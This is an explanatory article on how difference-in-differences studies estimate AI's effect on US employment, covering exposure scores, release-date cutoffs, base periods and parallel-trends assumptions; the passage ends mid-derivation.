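# Difference-in-differences studies of AI and jobs: release dates as before-and-after lines, and the confounding effect of the business cycle

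## The question and the basic comparison

Difference-in-differences is a method for estimating the effect of an event when nobody could run an experiment. An economist measures how much an outcome changed over some period in a group the event affected, then subtracts the change over the same period in a group it affected less or not at all. Since 2023 this has become a common way to look for the effect of artificial intelligence on jobs. The event is usually OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The groups are occupations, sorted by how much of their work such a system could do or speed up, and the outcome is employment, unemployment, pay or hiring.

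### Why a fall in employment is not enough

Suppose that the number of customer service agents fell by 8 percent in the three years after an AI model's release. AI may have eliminated many of those jobs or none of them, because employers also cut jobs when borrowing becomes more expensive, when customers spend less, or when they hired too many people the year before. The effect of AI is the difference between the occupation's actual employment and what its employment would have been without AI. Economists call the second number the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

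National totals do not reveal AI's effect on jobs. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, with payroll employment essentially flat over the month. AI could have moved either figure slightly up or down without anyone being able to tell. A March 2026 labor market study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasted AI with Covid. The pandemic raised unemployment so steeply within weeks that economists hardly needed statistics to see it. The effects of AI may look more like those of the internet or of trade with China, which the business cycle can hide.

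A second group is needed because unemployment can rise for reasons other than AI. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted US occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, with financial examiners near the top and dancers and construction helpers near the bottom. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed group. The first increase could look like early damage from AI if taken alone, but it was 0.64 points smaller than the second, so whatever raised unemployment in those years affected the least exposed workers most.

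### The comparison in four numbers

The employment figures in this table are invented.

| | Before release | After release | Change, percent | Change, log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 500,000 | 460,000 | −8.0 | −8.3 |
| Less exposed occupations | 800,000 | 776,000 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Difference | | | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The less exposed occupations are used to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed ones without AI. If the more exposed occupations had also shrunk by 3 percent, they would have ended with 485,000 jobs. They ended with 460,000, so the estimated effect is a loss of 25,000 jobs, or 5.2 percent of 485,000. The three versions of the answer (5.0 percentage points, 5.2 percent and 5.3 log points) differ only in their units. Economists mostly work in log points, hundredths of a natural logarithm, which are close to percentages when changes are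 small and can be added and subtracted directly. Comparing the two groups' raw job losses would be a mistake because the groups differ in size.

The estimate changes if the second row changes, even when the top row stays the same. If the less exposed occupations had also lost 8 percent, the estimate would be zero. If they had lost 12 percent, it would be positive and would count as evidence that AI had helped the exposed occupations, even though those occupations still lost 40,000 jobs.

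The subtraction removes only the effects that were the same for both groups. Suppose that, even without AI, higher interest rates would have cut employment by 7 percent in the exposed occupations and 3 percent in the others. Interest rates would then account for four of the five points, and the table alone could not show this. Most disputes over these studies are about that possibility.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, followed US workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the basis for the paper's headline result that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is about 19 percent below where it would be if it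 had kept pace with the others. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the pattern descriptive and do not present it as a causal estimate.

### The same comparison as a regression

With hundreds of occupations and many months of data, economists replace the table with an equation:

$$\ln E_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \theta\,(X_o \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

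Here $E_{ot}$ is employment in occupation $o$ in period $t$. The occupation effect $\alpha_o$ is a constant that absorbs everything permanent about an occupation, such as its size. The period effect $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that changed employment in all occupations by the same proportion in a given period. $X_o$ is the occupation's exposure to AI, $Post_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is the remaining noise, and the coefficient $\theta$ is the estimate.

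This reproduces the table when $X_o$ is 1 for the more exposed group and 0 for the less exposed one. Employment changes by $\delta_1 - \delta_0$, which is −3.0 log points, in the less exposed group and by $\delta_1 - \delta_0 + \theta$, which is −8.3 log points, in the more exposed group. The difference between the two changes is $\theta$, which is −5.3 log points.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, start from this equation and count an occupation as exposed if its score is above the median. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) takes up a version that it describes as common in the field. That version uses whether an individual has a job as the outcome, adds state effects to the occupation and year effects, and makes $X_o$ a graded score. It treats 2022 as "before" and 2023 and 2024 as "after", though other authors draw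 the line elsewhere.

### What "exposed" means

In *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026) reduces exposure to two questions, which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. The most widely used answer comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks in O\*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. They judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality.

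A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, 0.5 if it would need additional software built on top of it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, which Eloundou and her co-authors call β, is the average over its tasks, with the tasks that O\*NET designates as core counting double. For example, a hypothetical occupation with three core tasks scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and two supplementary tasks scored 0 has a β of 0.5, because the weighted scores add up to 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4 and the weights add up to 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

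When $X_o$ is a score of this kind, $\theta$ corresponds to a move from 0 to 1, which is wider than the range across broad occupational groups. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, averaged detailed scores within each of the 22 major groups in US statistics. The averages run from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical occupations. A $\theta$ of −10 log points would therefore mean a gap of under 7 log points between these two groups.

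The score does not indicate whether AI will add or remove jobs. If AI halves the time a task takes, an employer may cut staff, or may sell more of the cheaper service and hire. The score also reflects what annotators judged technically possible in early 2023, when they had text and code in mind and treated image handling as an add-on. Models have improved greatly since then. Nor does the score measure adoption, meaning actual use. For example, the annotators gave the highest score to authorizing drug refills by pharmacies, but Anthropic had not observed its own model doing that work.

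Why, then, do economists not simply measure use? Chen and colleagues give the standard reason. Firms and workers take up AI partly in response to how business is going, so a measure of actual use would carry wage and employment shocks into the comparison. The price of relying on potential is that they estimate a response to the *availability* of AI, averaged over occupations that took it up early, late or hardly at all. (Rival exposure scores also rank some occupations differently.)

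### No untouched group

In a textbook difference-in-differences study, one group receives the treatment and the other does not. But ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, and Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. Because almost no group is unexposed to AI, economists compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones.

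*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) describes a 1992 study by the economist David Card of a rise in the federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. Card related the change in each state's teenage employment to the share of its teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum. The larger that share, the larger the state's dose of the policy. In studies of AI, an exposure score measures each occupation's dose in the same way.

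*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) states that AI may improve in the less exposed occupations too, as long as it improves more in the highly exposed ones. The estimate is therefore relative. If AI also caused the 3 percent fall among the less exposed in the invented table, its true effect on the exposed group is a fall of 8 percent, but the regression still gives about 5, because the period effect includes the other 3 points. Economists need further assumptions to turn such a result into a national count of jobs lost or gained.

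The groups also differed before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic found that, just before the release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than workers with no measured exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. The occupation effects account for these differences as long as they stay constant, but a shock that hits well-paid office workers in particular could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

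### Where the figures come from

Economists rely on four main kinds of records, and each leaves some people out.

The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, samples about 60,000 eligible households. BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* explains that people count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, whether or not they receive benefits. The survey covers employees, the self-employed and people outside the labor force, and it records age, schooling and occupation. Because the sample is limited, estimated employment must change by about 600,000 in a month before BLS considers the change statistically significant, and few respondents fall into narrow groups such as programmers under 26. Many young people looking for a first job have no previous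 occupation to which an exposure score could apply. The series also has no data for October 2025, when a federal shutdown stopped the survey.

The official payroll survey, which collects data from employers, is much steadier than the CPS on national totals, where a monthly change of about 136,000 jobs is enough to be statistically significant. But it reports jobs by industry, so occupational exposure scores cannot be applied to it directly, and its response rate fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*. Much of the argument over young workers therefore rests on private records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six US workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses a sample of 25,000 firms from these records, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November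 2022. The sample covers more than 730 occupations by month and age, in more detail than the CPS offers. But it excludes firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years, and the lab warns that it does not represent the whole US labor market. Its jobs are also concentrated in exposed occupations, with only 6.4 percent in the least exposed fifth of occupations and 38.3 percent in the most exposed fifth.

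State benefit programs send the Department of Labor monthly counts of unemployment-insurance claims. Frank and colleagues divide the number of claimants from each occupational group by employment in that group to get a monthly risk of unemployment. These records miss people who cannot or do not claim, such as graduates who have never had a job and laid-off analysts who take worse-paid work the next week. They also sort occupations into only 22 major groups, so programmers and statisticians are counted together.

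Job postings, which firms such as Lightcast collect from the web, show changes in hiring plans before those changes reach payrolls. However, they do not show whether anyone was hired, and, as Anthropic points out, a drop in postings for one role may coincide with a rise in postings for a related one.

### Dates to keep in mind

- March 2020: the Covid-19 pandemic shuts down much of the US economy. Unemployment rises most in work that people have to do in person, which is mostly work with low AI exposure.
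- 2021: employers rehire at great speed, above all in technology. Advertisements for software developers peak in early 2022.
- March 2022: the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes the first of a series of interest-rate rises, the steepest in four decades.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Late 2024: OpenAI releases the first widely available reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.
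- 2025 and 2026: agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, come into use at work.

AI kept improving between these dates. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the longest task a leading model completes on half its attempts doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. When ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, and job advertisements for programmers were already falling.

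## Turning release dates into periods before and after

The variable $Post_t$ in the regression switches from 0 to 1 on a chosen date, and economists disagree about which date to use. They also have to choose which earlier months to use as the baseline and how to summarize the later ones. Those choices can triple an estimate from the same data, as the invented series below shows. Each figure is the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, in log points, relative to its level just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

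| 2021 | 2022 | Just before release | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6 | −10 |

### Which date counts

The release date is the easiest to defend, because nobody disputes it and no employer could have used ChatGPT before then.

A chatbot affects employment only once people use it at work or employers expect that they will. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, until August 2023. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of US firms reported using AI, according to *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, an analysis by the macroeconomic policy group Employ America. That figure counts a five-person plumbing business the same as a bank, so it understates the share of workers whose employers used AI. Even so, an economist who starts the "after" period in December 2022 includes many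 months in which most employers had not adopted AI.

Employers may still have reacted early. A firm that expects software to do a junior analyst's work next year can stop hiring junior analysts now. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, describes an immediate and lasting fall in the hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds after ChatGPT appeared, in the industry-state combinations most exposed to AI. Employers acting on expectations could have caused the fall, but so could some other shock that reached the same industries in late 2022. The speed of the fall is a reason to take that second possibility seriously, because so few firms were using AI at the time.

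Some people put the date much later. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If Andreessen is right, the three years most studies count as "after" belong in the "before" period.

When the effect of AI grows over time, a poorly chosen date makes the estimate understate it. With equal weight on every quarter, $\theta$ is the average gap after the switch minus the average gap before it. If the switch comes at ChatGPT's release and the base is the level just before it, the "after" period has fourteen quarters and the estimate is (4 × −1 + 4 × −3 + 4 × −6 + 2 × −10) / 14, or −4.3. The small gaps of 2023 and 2024 pull this average toward zero. If the switch instead comes in January 2025, when reasoning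 models were spreading, and 2023 and 2024 serve as the base, the average gap after the switch is −7.3 because those small gaps are left out. The estimate is only −5.3, however, because the average gap of −2 that had already opened up before the switch is subtracted.

### Which months to measure from

The estimate subtracts the gap in the base period from the later gap, so the base period matters as much as what happens afterwards. Relative to its level just before release, the gap in the first half of 2026 is −10. Relative to its 2021–2022 average of +2.5, it is −12.5.

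Both figures are arithmetically correct, so the choice between them depends on which base better represents what the gap would have been in 2026 without AI. Late 2022 is the better base if exposed occupations had only a temporary lead in 2021, due to a hiring boom that had to end. If that lead was normal, an earlier base is better, and the estimated effect is larger.

The same question arises with real data in Employ America's figures on recent graduates. Graduates have a higher employment rate than workers in general, and the gap peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021. It shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after. Measuring from a peak nearly always shows a decline, and an economist who does so here finds a loss of 1.6 points by late 2023, more than a third of which happened before ChatGPT's release.

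The pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 especially bad starting points for before-and-after comparisons. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) divided US occupations into four groups by how much their exposure to AI has increased since before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2020, the unemployment rate rose by about 16 percentage points in the group with the smallest increase, which includes dishwashers and roofers, and by about 5 points in the group with the largest. The two groups then recovered at different speeds through 2022. In a comparison that starts in 2020 or 2021, the return of restaurant workers to their jobs therefore looks like a relative decline in office work. Dominski and his co-authors' own estimates for young workers are negative in three-year comparisons that end between mid-2023 and late 2024, but they do not attribute those results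 to AI because the base periods fall in the pandemic.

If the base period is a single month, any fluctuation in that month affects every later estimate. If exposed occupations happened to have 1 percent more workers than usual that month, every later gap would be a point too negative. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors can use November 2022 alone because it has millions of workers. The CPS has far fewer, with only about a hundred respondents per quarter in its median occupation. A longer base period averages out one-month fluctuations but includes earlier years, when other conditions were different.

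A base that starts after the release has the opposite problem. If the base is all of 2023 in the invented series, the gap in 2026 is −9 instead of −10, because the base already includes a one-point gap.

### One average, an endpoint or a figure for every month

Even with the date and the base settled, an economist can either pool all the months after the release into one average, as Anthropic does in its March 2026 study, or report only the gap at the end. In the invented series, the pooled average is −4.3 and the gap at the end is −10.

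The pooled average uses all the data and so has the smaller statistical error. But it doesn't measure the effect at any particular moment, and it changes with the date on which the data end. In the example, the average is −2 with data to the end of 2024, −3.3 with another year of data, and −4.3 with data to mid-2026. Two economists who run the same regression a year and a half apart will therefore publish different numbers even if they agree with each other.

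An endpoint shows how large the gap is now, which is usually what people want to know. For example, *You're (not) Hired* reports that ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds was down 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations. But an endpoint rests on only a few months of data, so it also reflects whatever else happened in those months.

The third option is an event study, which replaces the single switch with a separate coefficient for each period:

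$$\ln E_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \sum_{k \neq b} \theta_k \,(X_o \times \mathbf{1}[t = k]) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=k]$ is 1 in period $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the base period, which has no coefficient. Each $\theta_k$ is the gap in period $k$ minus the gap in period $b$. These coefficients are less precise than the pooled average, but together they show when the gap opened, which can change the interpretation. In February 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the fall in young workers' employment in its payroll data, under stricter controls, was statistically significant only after 2024, which a pooled average starting in 2022 would not have shown.

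The same invented series supports all of these estimates:

| Before | After | Estimate, log points |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Average of 2023 and 2024 | −3.0 |
| Just before release | Average of 2023 to mid-2026 | −4.3 |
| Average of 2023 and 2024 | Average of 2025 to mid-2026 | −5.3 |
| Average of 2021 and 2022 | Average of 2023 to mid-2026 | −6.8 |
| 2023 | First half of 2026 | −9.0 |
| Just before release | First half of 2026 | −10.0 |
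| Average of 2021 and 2022 | First half of 2026 | −12.5 |

The top row uses the periods that *Who Uses AI?* describes as common in the field, and it gives the smallest figure.

### Why the same months of the year

Construction and farm work shrink in winter, and shops hire for the holidays. Office jobs, which are mostly more exposed to AI, vary less over the year. The period effect $\delta_t$ removes only the seasonal changes that all occupations share, so it does not remove these differences. An economist who compared the summer of 2025 with the following winter would therefore find that employment in exposed occupations had risen relative to other occupations, as it does every winter.

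Seasonal effects can be large. Fairlie and Wu found that new graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as each graduating class starts looking for work. Someone who compared February 2026 with July 2026 would see a steep rise and could wrongly attribute it to an AI model released in between.

Economists avoid seasonal distortion by comparing the same quarter in different years, so that patterns that repeat every year cancel out. Comparisons with the fourth quarter of 2025 are slightly less reliable because the CPS data for October are missing, leaving only November and December.

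### Four kinds of AI, each with its own dates

With a single cutoff date in 2022, the chatbot of that year and the agents of 2026 count as the same event. Dominski, Boes and Lee instead divide the technology into four stages and give each new kind of system two dates, its release and what they call its inflection, the point from which they judge that it was in wide use.

| Stage | Release | Inflection | Average exposure score, 0 to 100 |
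|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine learning before chatbots | | | 12 |
| 2. Chatbots | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | March 2023 | 27 |
| 3. Reasoning models | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | January 2025 | 36 |
| 4. Agents | May 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Code) | January 2026 | 45 |

The evidence for the inflection dates comes mostly from product launches and user numbers. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and OpenAI released its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free reasoning model whose app became the most downloaded in the United States within a week, and OpenAI opened its o3-mini model to all ChatGPT users. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and Claude Code's weekly users doubled between 1 January and mid-February. These events are reasonable markers of when the public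 noticed a new kind of system, but weaker evidence of when employers such as call centers and insurance offices changed their staffing levels. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, so its growth is especially weak evidence about other occupations.

To measure exposure at each stage, Dominski and colleagues used three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They first had a model split each of the 19,281 tasks in O\*NET into smaller pieces. The three models then judged, for every piece and every stage, how much of the time AI could save, whether AI could complete the piece alone, and whether people would keep a lasting advantage at it. A task's score is

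$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[A + B + (100 - C)\right]$$

where $A$ is the percentage of time saved, $B$ the percentage of the task, by time, that AI could complete alone, and $C$ the percentage on which people keep an advantage. A hypothetical task with $A = 40$, $B = 30$ and $C = 60$ scores (40 + 30 + 40) / 3, or about 37. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and tasks that more of its workers perform count for more.

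Their main measure is the *change* in an occupation's score from stage 1 to stage 4. Computer programmers' exposure rose by 65 points and dishwashers' by 9. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation.

Dominski and his co-authors prefer the change in exposure to its level because the level partly reflects lasting features of a job, such as how digital or analytical it is, that are also associated with education and pay. The change also matches reported AI use better. In a survey covering 141 occupations, the share of workers who said they used generative AI had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in exposure, 0.57 with the stage 4 level, and none with the stage 1 score.

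### From early 2023 to early 2026

Their headline estimate is a long difference. They take each occupation's employment in the first quarter of 2026, subtract its employment in the first quarter of 2023, do the same for the second quarters, and relate the results to the change in exposure:

$$Y_{o,t} - Y_{o,t-3} = \beta\,\Delta E_o + \gamma' C_{o,t-3} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

Here $Y_{o,t}$ is the outcome in occupation $o$, $t-3$ is the same quarter three years earlier, and $\Delta E_o$ is the change in exposure, in standard deviations. $C_{o,t-3}$ is a set of twelve characteristics of the occupation's workforce in that earlier quarter, such as the shares who were women, under 30 or college graduates. Subtracting the earlier outcome removes anything permanent about an occupation, as the occupation effect does in the earlier regression. They also ran a placebo test on the quarters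 from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, when generative AI could not have had an effect, comparing them with the same quarters three years earlier.

| Number of workers, log points per standard deviation of exposure change | First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.89 (1.45) | 0.49 (1.25) |
| Under 30 | −8.20 (1.92) | −0.70 (2.06) |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.80 (2.58) | −1.34 (2.27) |
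| Under 30, bachelor's degree or more | −2.87 (3.46) | −1.39 (3.13) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. Economists usually treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error, and the estimate for all workers is smaller than that. Its 95 percent range runs from about −4.7 to +1.0, so either a modest loss or a small gain is possible. The decline among workers under 30 is clear, with a range of about −12 to −4.4. The two results are consistent, because workers under 30 are about a quarter of employment and a quarter of 8.2 is about 2, which is close to the estimate for all workers.

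The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so the estimate implies that the number of young workers grew by 21 log points less in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed. In the raw figures, the number of young workers fell by 9.3 log points in the most exposed quarter between early 2023 and early 2026 and rose by 3.0 in the least exposed, a gap of 12.3. The rest of the 21-point gap comes from adjusting for workforce characteristics and fitting a straight line through all occupations.

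Office and administrative support accounts for 42 percent of the estimated relative decline for workers under 30, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most, account for only 2 percent. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. As in the payroll study, much of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

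Unemployment among young workers did not rise in exposed occupations (−0.04 points, standard error 0.30). The CPS counts unemployed people under their last occupation, so layoffs would raise this rate, but young people who were never hired would not appear in it. Dominski and his co-authors conclude that employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying them off. They also followed respondents from month to month and found fewer people without jobs entering exposed occupations, though that evidence is weaker.

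Small changes to the window affect some of the other outcomes. When Dominski and his co-authors averaged pairs of quarters, which moved part of the base period back to late 2022, the estimated rise in unemployment for all workers went from 0.16 points (not significant) to 0.29 points (significant). The estimated rise in average pay fell from 1.94 log points to 0.49, and the estimate for total employment hardly changed.

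The headline result for young workers depends heavily on the end date. The estimate is −3.18 log points (standard error 2.66) in the three-year comparison ending in the last quarter of 2025, and −8.16 in the one ending a quarter later. With the base moved back to 2022, the four comparisons ending in 2025 together give −4.38. Dominski and his co-authors acknowledge that the 8 percent figure rests on the two quarters of 2026 and that comparisons ending in 2025 give 3 to 5 percent.

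A five-point jump in one quarter does not necessarily mean that employers cut young staff in January 2026, because moving the end of a three-year comparison forward a quarter also moves its beginning. The gap may have widened at the start of 2026, or young workers in exposed occupations may have had an unusually good first quarter in 2023, which would make the later fall look larger. Sampling error also explains some of the jump, since each estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

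Dominski and his co-authors name two weaknesses that follow from their dates. The base period straddles the chatbot inflection of March 2023, so they have to assume that employers had not yet responded to chatbots in the first half of that year. If employers had, the base already contains part of the effect and the estimate is too small. The data also contain only two quarters of what they call the agent stage, too few to separate the effect of agents from anything else that changed in early 2026.

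The second problem is more serious because the striking part of the estimate comes from those two quarters. The decline is also largest in customer service and office support, while the evidence that agents took off in January 2026 relies on a programming tool. Agents may well have reached call centers by then, but these dates do not show that they had.

The result survives several other tests. The estimate is −8.45 without computer and mathematical occupations, and −9.72 when comparing each occupation only with others in the same major group. The models that scored exposure ran in 2026, so their scores could reflect which jobs had declined. Dominski and his co-authors therefore also tried the 2023 scores by Eloundou and her co-authors, and got −10.30. Controlling for remote work weakens the result most, by almost half in some versions.

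### Following each step in exposure

The long difference uses only the two ends of the period. In a second design, Dominski, Boes and Lee use every quarter from the start of 2023 to mid-2026 and let each occupation's exposure rise in steps. An occupation has its stage 1 score in the first quarter of 2023, its stage 2 score from the second quarter, its stage 3 score from the first quarter of 2025 and its stage 4 score from the first quarter of 2026:

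$$Y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\, E_o^{step}(t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

The occupation effect $\alpha_o$ and the quarter effect $\delta_t$ work as before. Every occupation's score rises at each step, but some rise much more than others. Programmers' scores rose by 53 points over the first two steps and by 11 at the third, while roofers' rose by 7 and then 2.5. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether, in the quarters after each step, employment fell more in the occupations whose scores rose more.

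The estimate for workers under 30 is −5.05 log points per standard deviation of the score in force, with a standard error of 2.11. For all workers it is −0.60, which is indistinguishable from zero. For workers under 30, the estimate is −3.46 before 2025 and −4.35 from 2025 onward. These estimates are too close to show that reasoning models made a difference.

This design gives a smaller number than the headline because it averages over fourteen quarters, only two of which belong to the agent stage. The pooled average in the invented series is smaller than the endpoint for the same reason. The design also has just one quarter at stage 1, so it provides very little information about the arrival of chatbots. It works best if employers respond in the same quarter that a score rises. A firm that took a year to change its hiring would be reacting to chatbots in 2024, when the score was not changing.

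Dominski and his co-authors also ran this regression with a sample starting in the third quarter of 2021. Two of the four results below show either no effect or a clear one, depending on the starting date.

| Change per standard deviation of exposure, all workers | Starting in early 2023 | Starting in mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, log points | −0.60 (1.35) | 0.68 (1.24) |
| Unemployment rate, percentage points | 0.09 (0.13) | 0.30 (0.11) |
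| Real hourly earnings, log points | −0.12 (0.73) | −1.38 (0.50) |
| Part-time share, percentage points | −0.78 (0.28) | −0.70 (0.19) |

With the earlier start date, exposed occupations appear to have higher unemployment and lower pay. A more likely explanation than AI is that less exposed occupations were still recovering from the pandemic in late 2021 and 2022, when their unemployment was falling and the lowest wages were rising fast. Only the decline in part-time work is about the same with either start date.

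### How the same project reached different results in 2025

The first version of this research, published by Dominski and Lee in July 2025, reported broader damage. It compared October 2022 to March 2023 with October 2024 to March 2025. Occupations with larger increases in exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours, and the losses were larger for workers under 30 and over 50.

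The November 2026 version finds no clear change in total employment or unemployment, slightly longer hours in its headline comparison, and no significant decline in the number of workers aged 50 to 64 (−0.83, standard error 1.88). This does not show that the losses reported in 2025 were reversed, because the two versions cover different periods and score exposure differently. The earlier version's base period begins two months before ChatGPT's release and ends in the month of the chatbot inflection. In 2025 Dominski and Lee used five stages, including separate ones for early chatbots and for systems that handle images and video, and asked the models for a single percentage per task.

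With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the dates. The decline among workers under 30 appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than results that appear in only one.

### Declining to pick a date

Fairlie and Wu respond to the disagreement over dates by not fixing one. They compare the summer of 2026 with each of the previous four summers to see whether it stands out. They chose 2026 because it may be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect on new graduates to be visible. Their sample is people aged 22 to 25 in the CPS who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying.

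TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports that the unemployment rate for this group was 7.3 percent in the summer of 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024. Unemployment therefore rose by one percentage point from 2022 but fell by half a point from 2024. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes any base year hard to justify, and comparing several keeps the conclusion from depending on one.

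They then turned this into a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing recent graduates with older graduates and with people of the same age without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. They also counted people the official rate leaves out, those who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. When they sorted workers by occupation instead, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was correlated with the availability of remote work.

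Fairlie and Wu describe recent patterns and do not make strong claims about cause. Their approach avoids the risk of choosing a bad date, but it cannot detect an effect that arrived gradually. Of the summers they compare, only 2022 came before ChatGPT. If AI had been making it harder for graduates to find work since 2023, the summers of 2023 to 2025 would already reflect that, and 2026 would look normal beside them. Unemployment can also stay flat while good jobs disappear, because a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

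Fairlie and Wu's finding is compatible with the decline that Dominski, Boes and Lee report, since that decline is largest among young people without a degree and the estimate for young graduates is small and uncertain. But if AI has reduced the hiring of young people without degrees, comparing graduates with them, as Fairlie and Wu do, is a poor way to estimate what would have happened to graduates without AI. Older graduates may be a better comparison group, although they too work mostly in exposed occupations.

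## The assumptions behind the comparison, and the error when they fail

An economist choosing between older graduates and young people without degrees as a comparison group has to judge which group changed as new graduates would have changed without AI. Every difference-in-differences study relies on an assumption about that counterfactual. Let $Y_{o0}$ and $Y_{o1}$ be the employment of occupation $o$ before and after a release, in log points, and let $Y_{o1}(x)$ be what its later employment would be if its exposure to AI were $x$. Then $Y_{o1}(0)$ is the outcome in a world without AI. Economists observe only $Y_{o1}(X_o)$, where $X_o$ is the occupation's actual exposure.

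### Parallel trends

Parallel trends is the assumption that, without AI, employment would have changed by the same average amount at every level of exposure:

$$E[\,Y_{o1}(0) - Y_{o0}(0) \mid X_o = x\,] \ \text{ is the same for every } x$$

Fixed differences between occupations do not break this assumption. But the two groups must respond alike, on average, to everything other than AI, and they involve very different kinds of work. From the bottom to the top quarter of the exposure change that Dominski, Boes and Lee measured, the share of workers with a bachelor's degree rises from 11 to 63 percent and the average hourly wage from about $21 to $46. The share working part-time falls from 23 to 8 percent, and the share under 30 from about a third to under a fifth. A drop in restaurant spending mostly affects the bottom quarter, while a freeze on corporate budgets mostly affects the top.

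The parallel-trends assumption also depends on the units. Suppose that unexposed workers earn $21 an hour, exposed workers earn $46, and both wages rise by 10 percent. The two wages have changed equally in log points, but one has risen by $2.10 and the other by $4.60, so an economist working in dollars would find a $2.50 gain for exposed workers. As the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains, parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in the logarithm of wages. Chen and colleagues worked in dollars and found that, between December 2022 and August 2025, inflation-adjusted weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the other half. The exposed half earned more to begin with, so part of that $45 difference would have appeared even if pay had grown by the same percentage everywhere.

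### The error from a shock that hits unevenly

When parallel trends fails because of some other event, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose that an occupation's employment follows

$$Y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(X_o \times Post_t) + \lambda_o F_t + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

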